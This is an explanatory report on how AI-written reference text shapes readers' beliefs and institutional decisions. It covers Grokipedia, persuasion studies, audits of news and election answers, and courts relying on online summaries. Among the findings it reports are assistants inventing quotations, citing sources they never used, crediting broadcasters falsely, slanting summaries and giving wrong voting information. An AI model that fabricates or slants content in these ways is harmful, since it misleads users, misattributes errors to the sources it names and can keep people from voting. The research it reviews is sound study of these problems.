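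Readers of all three AI versions did better on the quiz than readers of Wikipedia. A slanted text can therefore be a good way to learn facts, and answering every question correctly gives a reader no reason to suspect that the text also influenced their opinions. Telling people that AI had written a summary did not significantly change how much they remembered.

### Why the subjects were obscure

Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, told Dolan (2026) in an interview for *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that he had thought there was a good chance of finding no effect. He believes the study found one because the events were unfamiliar, and that summaries of the September 11 attacks or the January 6 riot at the US Capitol would probably not have changed opinions, because many people already hold strong views about them.

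If he is right, the result doesn't apply to the articles that attract most of the controversy, since most people who look up George Floyd or Gaza already have an opinion. But people often consult a reference because they don't know the subject, and obscure subjects are where ChatGPT was most likely to cite Grokipedia in the Guardian's test. Thousands of little-read articles could together matter more than the few that critics examine closely.

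Another difficulty is that both events were protests by the left. A model that wrote warmly about whatever it was describing would sound liberal on a strike and conservative on a tax revolt. Koch and Posztos offered a similar explanation for Grokipedia's biographies of politicians. Supplementary tests by Shu and colleagues partly address this. GPT-4o also tended to give liberal framings to other events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, where warmth towards the participants would have had the opposite result. It did so even without the instruction to act as a historian. However, these tests examined only the texts, not their effect on readers. The researchers also expect latent bias to vary between models, so the size of the effect for GPT-4o is weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

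### Ranked search results

Concern that a neutral-looking source might influence its users predates chatbots. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported experiments in which undecided voters searched for information about candidates, with the results ordered to favour one candidate or another. Voters tended to prefer the candidate the order favoured, which Epstein and Robertson called the *search engine manipulation effect*. As with the summaries, a voter could open only genuine web pages and still get a one-sided picture. Epstein later reported a close replication on subjects other than elections.

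Tim Draws and colleagues (2021) tried to isolate the cause. They gave people equal numbers of search results for and against a position and varied only the order. The order had no detectable effect on how much people's attitudes changed. Further analysis suggested that people tend to adopt whichever view is more common among the pages they open. If so, ranking matters mainly because it affects what people read.

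In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used a setup closer to how people search today. Their 483 participants saw a page of ten results with an AI-written overview and listened to an AI-generated podcast, in either order. The material supported a position, opposed it or was balanced. Attitudes changed more on moderately controversial subjects, such as whether obesity is a disease, than on abortion, gun control or immigration, which fits Karell's guess about familiar events. They also changed more when people heard the podcast first. The study was exploratory and mixed several kinds of material, so it isn't a direct replication of the original search experiments.

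Readers of a single AI summary see only what the model selected, so they have less choice than readers of ten ranked links, who can skip the first one.

### When the AI is trying to persuade

Two large studies from December 2025 tested language models that were openly trying to change people's minds. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, after telling the model which side to argue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

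A fixed 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the model moved them 2.9 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. The fixed messages therefore had most of the effect of a conversation, which makes the result relevant to encyclopedias.

Of the eight strategies that the researchers gave the models, supplying information and evidence worked best, adding 2.3 points compared with a plain instruction to be persuasive. Stories and appeals to the user's moral values were less effective. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

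The developer's training choices also affected how persuasive a model was. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, and an August 2024 version moved them by 8.6. The two were thought to be the same size but differed in their later training. Chatbot users would have no obvious way to notice such a change.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports experiments on whether talking with a chatbot changes voters' opinions. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations raised support for the model's candidate by about two to three points out of 100, mostly among people who had opposed that candidate, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). In Massachusetts,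 where the subject was a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was more than ten points. Political advertising, on a realistic estimate, shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Across the countries and models tested, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones.

Shu and colleagues' default effect would be about 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, similar to the effect on support for Harris or Trump. This doesn't mean that a summary is as powerful as a campaign, because Americans had firm opinions about both candidates and few about a strike in 1919. A more useful comparison is within Shu and colleagues' experiment, where the default text had half the effect of the text written with liberal instructions.

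An AI can also change beliefs without being told to persuade. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with a model. Average belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 when the researchers told the model to persuade and by 11.6 when they told it only to inform, a difference well within the margin of error. Belief fell by 3.8 when they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's reasons for believing the theory had an estimated 79% of the effect of a whole conversation.

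The model told to inform still presented counterarguments to one particular belief, which is quite different from writing an encyclopedia entry. Even so, the result makes Shu and colleagues' finding more plausible. If facts account for most of the persuasion, a writer's choice of facts can change readers' opinions even when the writer doesn't intend to.

### Do small effects add up?

In Yale University's announcement, *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell calls the effects modest but says they "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts. He told Dolan that further research would have to establish whether they do. The participants read two texts in one sitting and gave their opinions immediately, so the experiment can't show whether the difference lasted.

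The best evidence on how long changes in opinion last comes from the persuasion studies. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month after people talked to GPT-4o. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, about a third remained after a month. Nobody has measured how long the effect of a short historical summary lasts.

The cumulative effect of reading summaries about the same issue depends heavily on how often someone reads them and how quickly the effects fade. Suppose someone reads one a month, each moves their opinion by 0.1 points on a five-point scale, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives to the next month. The total is 0.14 after the second summary and 0.156 after the third. It never exceeds 0.17, because the amount that fades each month eventually equals what the new summary adds. If the person instead reads a summary every week and the effects fade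 at the same rate, the total levels off at about half a point, which would be a substantial change.

Half a point is probably too high. Someone who reads about strikes every week will soon be familiar with the subject, and Karell expects a summary to have little effect on people with settled views. Regular readers will also come across other sources. Slight tilts in the same direction across many subjects could more plausibly add up to a change in a person's general outlook. To test that, researchers would have to follow people's reading for months.

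Small effects can also add up across people. Mor Naaman of Cornell University makes this argument about AI auto-complete, which suggests words as people type. His team had more than 2,500 people write short essays on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, some with suggestions from a biased model. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, he says that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to change the result of an election. That many votes can decide a close race, but a slightly different answer about standardised testing is a much smaller change than a different vote.

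### Warnings and suspicion

When readers know that a source may be slanted, whether they discount what it tells them seems to depend on exactly what they know.

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which people read AI-written arguments about policies that were labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human, or unlabeled. The arguments moved opinions by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label did not significantly change this effect, even though 95% of the people who saw the label believed it.

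People are less persuaded by an AI they suspect of political bias. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on a subject other than tariffs, such as rent control. ChatGPT tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message also showed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from that party (Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans).

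The six subjects included trade deficits and "Buy American" rules, but not tariffs themselves.

Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest warning. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. The transcripts show that the warned participants wrote and argued more rather than losing interest.

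The model and its instructions were the same in every group, so the warning changed how people responded to the source, not how slanted it was. The warning also made people less likely to accept a view that most economists hold. A reputation for bias can keep readers from being misled by a slanted text, but it can also keep them from accepting corrections from an accurate one.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a more general warning that didn't mention a party. It explained that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in attitudes by about 48%. Also saying which side the model would argue for made no significant difference. The warnings didn't significantly reduce trust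 in generative AI as a whole.

Other studies found no benefit from warnings. Naaman's team warned people about the biased auto-complete both before and after they wrote their essays, and he says in UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* that "nothing helped". In Costello and colleagues' study, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably reduce its influence, but the study could only have detected a reduction of more than about half. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes. Another possible explanation for the auto-complete result is that people find it harder to argue with words they have just accepted as their own.

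None of these experiments tested a warning on reference text. A warning that the model was instructed to persuade would be false for a default summary, where the slant is latent. A warning that the summary may emphasise one side would be accurate, but readers might soon ignore it if it appeared above every answer.

### No experiment yet on Grokipedia's readers

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives people Grokipedia articles and measures their opinions afterwards. Vlahos and colleagues observed in July that research on the site had mostly compared it with Wikipedia, and the later study by Koch and Posztos also analysed texts rather than readers. Shu and colleagues finished their experiment before Grokipedia existed.

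Their result may not apply to Grokipedia. GPT-4o's summaries were short and easy to read, while Grokipedia's rewritten articles were longer and harder to read than Wikipedia's in late 2025. Many visitors will read only the opening, so the order of the facts may matter more than the slant of the whole article. Any shift in opinion would probably also be in a different direction, since Grokipedia's rewritten articles on contested subjects tend to be to the right of Wikipedia's. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, the conservative text had a significant effect only on conservatives' opinions, but it came from a different model and may have been less persuasive.

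Tech Policy Press' *Grokipedia Won't Destroy Knowledge But It Might Divide Us More* argues that Grokipedia is unlikely to mislead the general public. It cites research by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, who found that media reports and some studies tend to overstate how much harmful content people see online. This is a reasonable argument about how many people will read Grokipedia, but it doesn't establish how the site affects its readers.

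An experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask people for their opinions, give them the Grokipedia article, the Wikipedia article or an unrelated text, and ask again immediately and a month later. The articles should cover both familiar and obscure subjects, and enough of them that no single article could determine the result. Researchers should tell only some of the readers where the text came from. Readers who know that an article is from Musk's encyclopedia may discount it or welcome it, depending on their politics, but people who read the same sentences in a chatbot's answer may never notice the source.

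## AI answers about news and elections

An AI assistant that searches the web to answer a question about the news can introduce an error or a slant when it chooses pages, summarizes them or adds links. Two large audits seem to have conflicting results on how often this happens. In October 2025, public broadcasters reported that 45% of the answers they checked contained at least one significant problem. In July 2026, a study of news summaries by AI browsers found them broadly accurate and less politically slanted than the original articles.

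### From the search to the links

A language model's training ends at some date, so a question about current events normally needs a search. Anthropic gave two of its Claude models more than 600 prompts about the 2026 midterm elections, and they searched the web for 92% and 95% of them. Anthropic concludes that users are "consistently routed to up-to-date information", but the models answered the other 8% and 5% without searching, and a search doesn't guarantee a current answer. In May 2025, Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that the Pope was Francis, citing a Wikipedia page about him, and added that he had died on April 21.

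That example is from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the report of the October 2025 audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The report also has many examples of badly chosen sources. Asked about bird flu, Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article to say that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini relied on two Kremlin web pages and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland. None of them mentioned the two constitutional changes that allowed Putin to rule for so long. Checking the dates in Gemini's answer would not have revealed this source bias.

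Condensing a source can change its meaning even when the source is good. In an answer to the BBC, Gemini wrote that buying disposable vapes would become illegal in Britain, but the new law banned selling and supplying them. Copilot took a Czech politician's praise of NATO from an interview and presented it as fact.

The links can also be wrong. Gemini's answer to the Canadian broadcaster CBC about the Los Angeles fires repeatedly credited CBC News, but none of its five links led there. For a question about the "Gulf of America", Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but used only three, and the unused pages included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. Finland's Yle calls such references "ceremonial citations". In an experiment by Li and Aral, links made people trust AI search more, even when the links were wrong or invented (cited in Møller, Bassignana and colleagues,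 2026, *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*).

### What the broadcasters' journalists found

Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part in the EBU audit, working in 14 languages. In late May and early June 2025, they asked the free versions of four assistants the same 30 questions, all of which had come from audiences. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers on five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, whether it added a point of view that wasn't in the source, and whether it gave a non-expert enough context. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues.

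| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

When lesser issues are included, 81% of answers had some problem. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and a significant lack of context affected 14%. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in those quotations. In an answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, for instance, Perplexity seems to have made up two quotations and rewritten a third.

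Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure. Without it, the share of answers with a significant issue would have been about 34%. Over half of Gemini's answers credited a broadcaster in a way that was false or impossible to verify, compared with at most 4% for any other assistant. The test may have encouraged this, because each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". The EBU suspects that Gemini mentioned the broadcaster without finding anything it had published. Ordinary users rarely type such an instruction, so they would probably see fewer false credits. But the instruction does not explain the factual errors well, because all four assistants made them at similar rates (18% to 22%).

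Assistants performed worst on fast-changing stories and on questions that called for a judgement, such as whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The broadcasters that graded the answers have a stake in the results. They compete with the assistants for audiences, and the same report asks regulators to look at how prominently AI products display public broadcasters' work. A journalist aware of this might be strict about whether an answer gives enough context. Grading depends less on judgment when the question is a plain fact, such as who the Pope is, and the report prints enough wrong answers of that kind to show that the problem was real.

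The assistants were improving. The BBC had run a similar test on its own six months earlier. The share of its answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in that test to 37%, even though the first test used paid versions of three of the assistants. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with samples of 362 and 237 answers. In the later test, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, and both companies have since replaced those models several times. In its press release, EBU (2025) raised the possibility of repeating the study on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

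### Summaries of one article at a time

Several web browsers now have a button that summarises the open page. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, tested three of them: Google Chrome, which uses Gemini; Microsoft Edge, which uses Copilot; and Perplexity's Comet. In February and March 2026, they opened 13,777 political articles in each browser and saved the resulting 41,331 summaries. The articles came from 15 American outlets, five on the left, five in the centre and five on the right.

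A language model, GPT-5.5, split each summary into sentences and checked every sentence against the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out, often true background. Edge did best, with 88.3% of sentences supported, and Chrome worst, with 76.6%. Accuracy hardly varied with the outlet's politics. The model's verdicts matched those of human checkers on 94% of a sample of 880 sentences.

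To measure slant, the researchers had another model, GPT-5.2, rate every article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right. About 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones got a summary closer to neutral. Summaries of neutral articles stayed neutral 94.7% of the time. The summaries also removed much of the anger and nearly all the clickbait.

The browsers reduced slant, but about seven in ten slanted articles got a summary that was no closer to neutral. Some of the improvement may be due to length, since a short text has less room for loaded phrases. A browser that summarises a single article can soften its adjectives but will rarely add facts that the author left out, so slant caused by omission is likely to remain.

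Summaries toned down 41% of articles favourable to Republicans but only 23% of those hostile to them, while for Democrats the two figures were almost equal. All three browsers showed this pattern. In Edge, 53% of right-leaning articles became more neutral when summarised, compared with 34% of left-leaning ones. Xia and colleagues suspect that this comes from how the articles express their views rather than from any preference in the browsers. That is plausible, because praise is easy to cut, whereas a report that a court has ruled against Donald Trump is bad news for him even in the plainest wording, and a summary couldn't make it neutral without leaving out the ruling. Whatever the cause, a reader who relied on Edge would get softened versions of conservative commentary more often than of liberal commentary. This would be a latent bias that readers couldn't notice without opening the original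 articles.

Softer language can also lose information. Xia and colleagues point out that a journalist's tone often conveys how urgent or important an event is, and that some people think an author's bias is easier to see in an openly opinionated article.

### Why both audits can be right

Xia and colleagues write that their result "revises the pessimistic picture" from earlier audits. It does so only in part, because a browser summarising an open page has a much easier task than an assistant answering a question. The browser doesn't have to search, choose between sources or work out which of two reports is later. It also doesn't need to cite anything, since the source is already on the screen. This leaves little room for sourcing errors, the largest category of failure in the EBU's audit.

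The audits also counted different things. The EBU counted answers with at least one problem, while Xia and colleagues counted sentences. The hand-checked summaries had about ten sentences each. If 2.5% of sentences contradict the article and the errors fall at random, about 22% of ten-sentence summaries (1 − 0.975¹⁰) would have at least one contradiction. About 85% (1 − 0.828¹⁰) would have at least one sentence that the article doesn't fully support. These figures are close to the EBU's 20% for significant accuracy problems and 81% for problems of any size.

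The closeness is partly luck. Errors probably cluster in the worst summaries, which would lower both percentages, and many of the contradictions were too trivial for a journalist to have marked as significant, such as a plural in place of a singular. But the calculation shows that a set of answers can be described as 83% accurate even though most of them have something wrong.

The two audits also defined accuracy differently. Xia and colleagues compared each summary with its article, so a faithful summary of a mistaken or outdated article could be rated fully accurate. The EBU's journalists checked whether the answer was true, which is closer to what readers want to know but harder to apply consistently across 14 languages. The browsers also had the advantage of newer models, because they were tested about nine months later.

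Neither audit shows whether assistants slant their answers to open questions to the left or right, because the EBU didn't measure political direction and the browsers started from articles that somebody else had chosen.

### Asking how to vote

Questions about election rules are hard for AI systems because the correct answer often changes from one state or year to the next. In a poll of 2,140 US adults in September 2026, 12% had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote, 10% to find out how to register, and 21% to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. Labow (2026) describes these users as few in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, which presents the poll for the research centre AP-NORC. However, a tenth of American adults is more than 20 million people.

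The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good ran the main test of chatbots' answers about voting logistics before the November midterms. NPR reported the results that month in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Across seven chatbots, 14% of the answers collected in October were wrong or out of date. Claude got one in three wrong, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7% or 8% wrong.

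Microsoft replied that it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface for software developers. The nonprofit answered that it got comparable results from Claude's website. If that is correct, inactive safeguards would not explain most of the errors.

Companies had raised the same objection in 2024. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that expert testers judged about half of the answers from several models inaccurate. Answers from Meta's Llama 2, for example, included the claim that Californians could vote by text message, which no American state allows. Meta objected that the testers had used the developer interface. Proof News' follow-up, *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, found that the public versions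 of Meta AI and Gemini performed better, because they gave stock replies or sent people to a government website. Anthropic said at the time that its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and the developer interface later. Errors in the developer version can still do harm, because voters may use it inside another company's app without knowing it.

Other tests produced very different error rates. *AI and Elections* (2026), by States United, an American group that works to protect elections, found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's in autumn 2025, and none in 402 answers the following January and February. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok.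 Forum AI also found that 90% failed on at least one of accuracy, bias and choice of sources.

Part of the gap comes from what counts as a wrong answer. States United did not count omissions as errors, but ChatGPT's list of candidates for governor was incomplete 88.9% of the time. Arizona, which had at least nine candidates and was still accepting more, caused most of the problem. A voter who sees four names has no reason to suspect that there are nine, and the missing candidates are likely to be the least known. The test also covered only two products and three states, so its 0% error rate does not guarantee that a voter elsewhere who asked Copilot in October got a correct answer.

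States United cares most about whether a chatbot sends people to their state's official election website, where they can check the answer. ChatGPT mentioned one in 39.4% of its answers overall and in 88.2% of its answers about where to vote, probably because ChatGPT can't look up a polling place without the voter's address. For questions about candidates, both products relied heavily on Wikipedia instead.

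Around February 2, 2026, in the middle of the test, Google replaced its written summaries for many election questions with a list of links. The average answer fell from 225 words to nine, while the number of links rose from under four to nearly ten. States United counts this as a loss because no sentence was left to point voters to the official site. But without a summary, Google also can't misstate a deadline. When a small error can keep someone from voting, Google's choice is easier to defend than States United's report suggests, though it would be more defensible if the official site always came first.

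If 12% of adults each asked one question about how to vote, and one answer in ten was wrong, as with ChatGPT, about one adult in eighty would get a wrong answer. Nobody has measured how many people who get a wrong answer check it elsewhere, or how many fail to vote because of it.

### Asking whom to vote for

In the AP-NORC poll, 10% of adults had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for. The Dutch Data Protection Authority tested chatbots for this purpose shortly before the Netherlands' parliamentary election of October 2025. Dutch voters have long had online voting aids, which ask for their opinions on a fixed list of statements and use a set formula to compare the answers with the parties' own positions. The authority gave four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat) the views of imaginary voters and asked which party suited those voters.

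In 56% of cases, the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first, though fifteen parties went on to win seats. One chatbot did so in over 80% of cases. The Christian Democrats almost never came first, even when the imaginary voter's views matched their programme. The centrist D66, which later won the election, and the centre-right VVD did not often come first either.

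The evidence against the chatbots is the mismatch between their advice and the voters' own stated views, not the election result, since a voting aid isn't meant to predict the winner. The pattern suggests that the models sorted people into left and right and then named the best-known party on that side. That would be a serious flaw in a country where coalitions depend on the parties in between. It doesn't look like support for one side, as the two favoured parties are bitter opponents.

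Something similar may happen in American races. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that current tools probably benefit the more vocal candidates. He said the tools would ideally draw on a checked database of candidates' positions rather than the whole internet. That would make them more like the Dutch voting aids, though somebody would have to decide what goes into the database.

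Two voters who ask AI about the same race may get different answers, so they can't easily compare what they were told. Researchers at MIT are collecting such answers, but they told the New York Times that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that one of the researchers, Adam Berinsky, still advised voters to be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

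Velez also argues that few voters without a chatbot would spend hours studying local candidates. A year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary web search, but he now thinks the AI tools are catching up. There is some evidence for this. Møller and colleagues cite British and American experiments in which chatbots improved people's political knowledge by about as much as a Google search did. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Debunking a story is fairly easy, however, if fact-checkers have already refuted it, and no comparable source exists for deciding which party best suits a particular voter.

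### Who gets the blame

When an AI assistant misreports a BBC article, it attributes its own mistake to the BBC. ChatGPT, for example, cited a BBC article for the claim that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a man was exonerated. According to the article, the police had begun the new investigation while his appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who graded the answer called it unfair to the police and said it would have led to an editorial complaint. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who follow invented links to its site and find nothing may think it has quietly deleted an article. The German broadcaster ZDF objected when assistants wrongly told users that it had no coverage of a subject.

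The best evidence on readers' reactions is a survey of 2,000 British adults by the BBC and the polling company Ipsos in May 2025. According to the EBU's report, 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. The BBC's *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* concludes that people who see a mistake blame the news provider as well as the AI developer. Only 36% said AI providers should ensure the accuracy and quality of the answers, according to Press Gazette.

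These are people's predictions about their own reactions. The survey did not test whether reading a faulty summary changed their trust in the BBC, and a question that mentions errors encourages harsher answers. The predictions also apply only if people notice the error. Just over a third of respondents said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, and they are unlikely to check for mistakes.

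In an experiment by Møller and colleagues, people mostly failed to notice when an AI assistant gave them false answers. In the experiment, 917 people answered questions about short videos, some with the assistant's help. For one group, the assistant was accurate for two rounds and then gave plausible but false answers in the third. Among people in that group who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, the share of correct answers fell to around 20%, but their confidence in their answers hardly changed. An assistant set up to give false answers after earning someone's trust is an extreme case, and watching a video takes more effort than opening a link. But if news readers behave at all similarly, many of a chatbot's errors won't reduce anyone's trust, and people will believe that the BBC reported something it didn't.

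A broadcaster can do little when a chatbot misquotes it. If a newspaper misquotes the BBC, anyone can see the article, and the BBC can ask for a correction. Only the person who asked sees a chatbot's answer, and the next person who asks may get a different one. The BBC will reply to someone who complains, but it can't correct the answer or find out who else received it.

Election offices are in a similar position, although there seems to be no survey of whom voters blame when a chatbot gives the wrong deadline. State and local officials are legally responsible for what they publish about voting, and AI companies have no comparable duty. A voter who arrives on the wrong day because a chatbot gave her the wrong date will have to deal with the officials, who have no record of the chatbot's answer.

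## Courts, government reports and schools that rely on such text

Officials look things up online too, and what they read can end up in a judgment, a government report or a lesson. The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment in Ireland on judges who didn't know about it. *Trial by Internet* (Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues, 2022) reported that new Wikipedia articles about past court decisions affected which decisions judges cited and how they discussed them. People wrote those articles, and the experiment ended almost two years before ChatGPT appeared.

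### Seventy-seven articles on Irish case law

Ireland has a common-law system, like England and the United States, so lower courts must follow the earlier decisions of higher ones, called precedents. Judges cite precedents to justify their conclusions. When the experiment began, Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles on Irish cases, which left the researchers free to choose important cases.

Law students and staff at Maynooth University wrote articles on 154 Supreme Court decisions. The researchers had matched the decisions in pairs from the same year and area of law, with similar citation records. They then published one article from each pair, chosen at random, and held back the other. They put 11 of the 77 chosen articles online in 2019 and the other 66 in May 2020, and counted citations until the end of 2020.

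*User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports that publishing an article about a decision raised citations of that decision by 0.12 a month, or 23% of the previous year's average. This result is weak on its own, because a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the articles had no effect. But nearly all of the increase came from the High Court, where citations rose by 66%, a result very unlikely to be due to chance. The study detected no effect in the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court.

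The High Court, which hears witnesses and establishes the facts, had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, compared with one for every 26 in the higher courts. Thompson and colleagues suggest that people short of time turned to the quickest source. This is plausible, though the courts differ in other ways.

The 66% effect is small in absolute terms, at about one extra High Court citation per article every eight months. High Court citations fell overall during the period, partly because of the pandemic. In the simplest version of the analysis, monthly citations fell by about 0.09 for decisions without a published article and rose by about 0.04 for those with one. The comparison is still fair because the pandemic affected both groups, but more of the gap comes from the decline in the first group than from the growth in the second.

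The researchers also used the unpublished articles to test whether judges' wording followed Wikipedia's. They measured how much each judgment's distinctive words overlapped with those in the article on the decision it cited. After publication, judgments became slightly more similar to the published articles than to the unpublished ones, by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference remained when the researchers removed quotations from the articles, although it was not statistically significant in every version of the test. The result suggests that judges picked up phrasing from the articles, rather than using Wikipedia only to find the original decisions.

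It is less clear whether the judges were reading Wikipedia themselves or repeating lawyers who had, because the researchers couldn't get the lawyers' filings. They point out that citations supporting the judge's conclusion increased while citations of decisions the judge distinguished did not, which suggests that judges or their staff were looking for support. But citations of distinguished decisions were only about a seventh as common to begin with, so a similar percentage increase would have been hard to detect. More than four-fifths of the extra High Court citations were neutral references to the legal background. The experiment didn't measure who won, so there is no evidence that an article changed the result of a case.

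### How far the result applies to AI

The articles were about as reliable as the researchers could make them. The students who wrote them had a university law library and supervision from staff, but nobody reading Wikipedia could have known that. As far as a judge could tell, the author might have had no legal training or might have wanted to influence a case. Convenience seems to have been enough reason for judges to use the articles.

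An AI answer is at least as convenient as a Wikipedia article, so it would probably influence judgments too, though the size of the effect is uncertain. A lawyer who thinks a Wikipedia article misstates a precedent can tell the court or correct the page, but may never learn what answer a chatbot gave the judge's clerk. Because the Irish articles were accurate, the experiment can't show whether a court would notice a false one.

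### Two withdrawn court orders

In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges missed false statements in their own orders. Julien Neals in New Jersey issued an opinion in June, and on July 20 Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. Between them, the rulings misquoted state law, referred to people who weren't in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The judges withdrew the rulings after litigants pointed out the errors.

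Chuck Grassley, the committee's Republican chairman, wrote to both judges in October and published their replies. The ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, one of the assistants in the broadcasters' audit. Neals blamed a law school intern. Both judges told Grassley that the drafts they signed had not gone through their chambers' usual review, according to Reuters' *2 federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025).

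Neals banned his clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions or orders and added several levels of review, while Wingate now requires a second person to review every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached. Wingate's rule looks more useful than Neals's ban, because the intern's law school already prohibited AI in internships and that hadn't stopped the intern, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). Printing the cases also catches citation mistakes that clerks make without AI. Other judges and law professors told Bloomberg Government that courts had more to gain from using AI than from banning it.

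The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sent interim guidance on AI to all federal judges and court staff on July 31, 2025, after both rulings. In a letter to Grassley, the office (2025) said that users should independently verify everything AI produces, should not delegate decisions to it, and remain accountable for the work. They should also "consider whether the use of AI should be disclosed". These are recommendations, and Grassley has asked for formal rules.

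Under this guidance, litigants may never learn that AI drafted part of a ruling. In these two cases they found out because the mistakes were obvious and the losing side had good reason to read closely. The kind of influence found in the Irish experiment, such as a slightly different choice of precedents, would be much harder to spot.

Grassley also asked the judges to restore the original orders to the public docket so that people could see what had changed, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Wikipedia's edit history lets readers see such changes even in trivial articles.

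### Seven studies that didn't exist

Nobody has a right to challenge a government report comparable to a litigant's right to challenge a court order. In May 2025, the "Make America Healthy Again" Commission, led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published an assessment of chronic disease in American children that cited hundreds of studies. A week later, the news site NOTUS found that seven of them did not exist. The report listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author of a paper on anxiety in adolescents. Keyes studies mental health, but told NOTUS that neither she nor her colleagues had been involved with any such paper.

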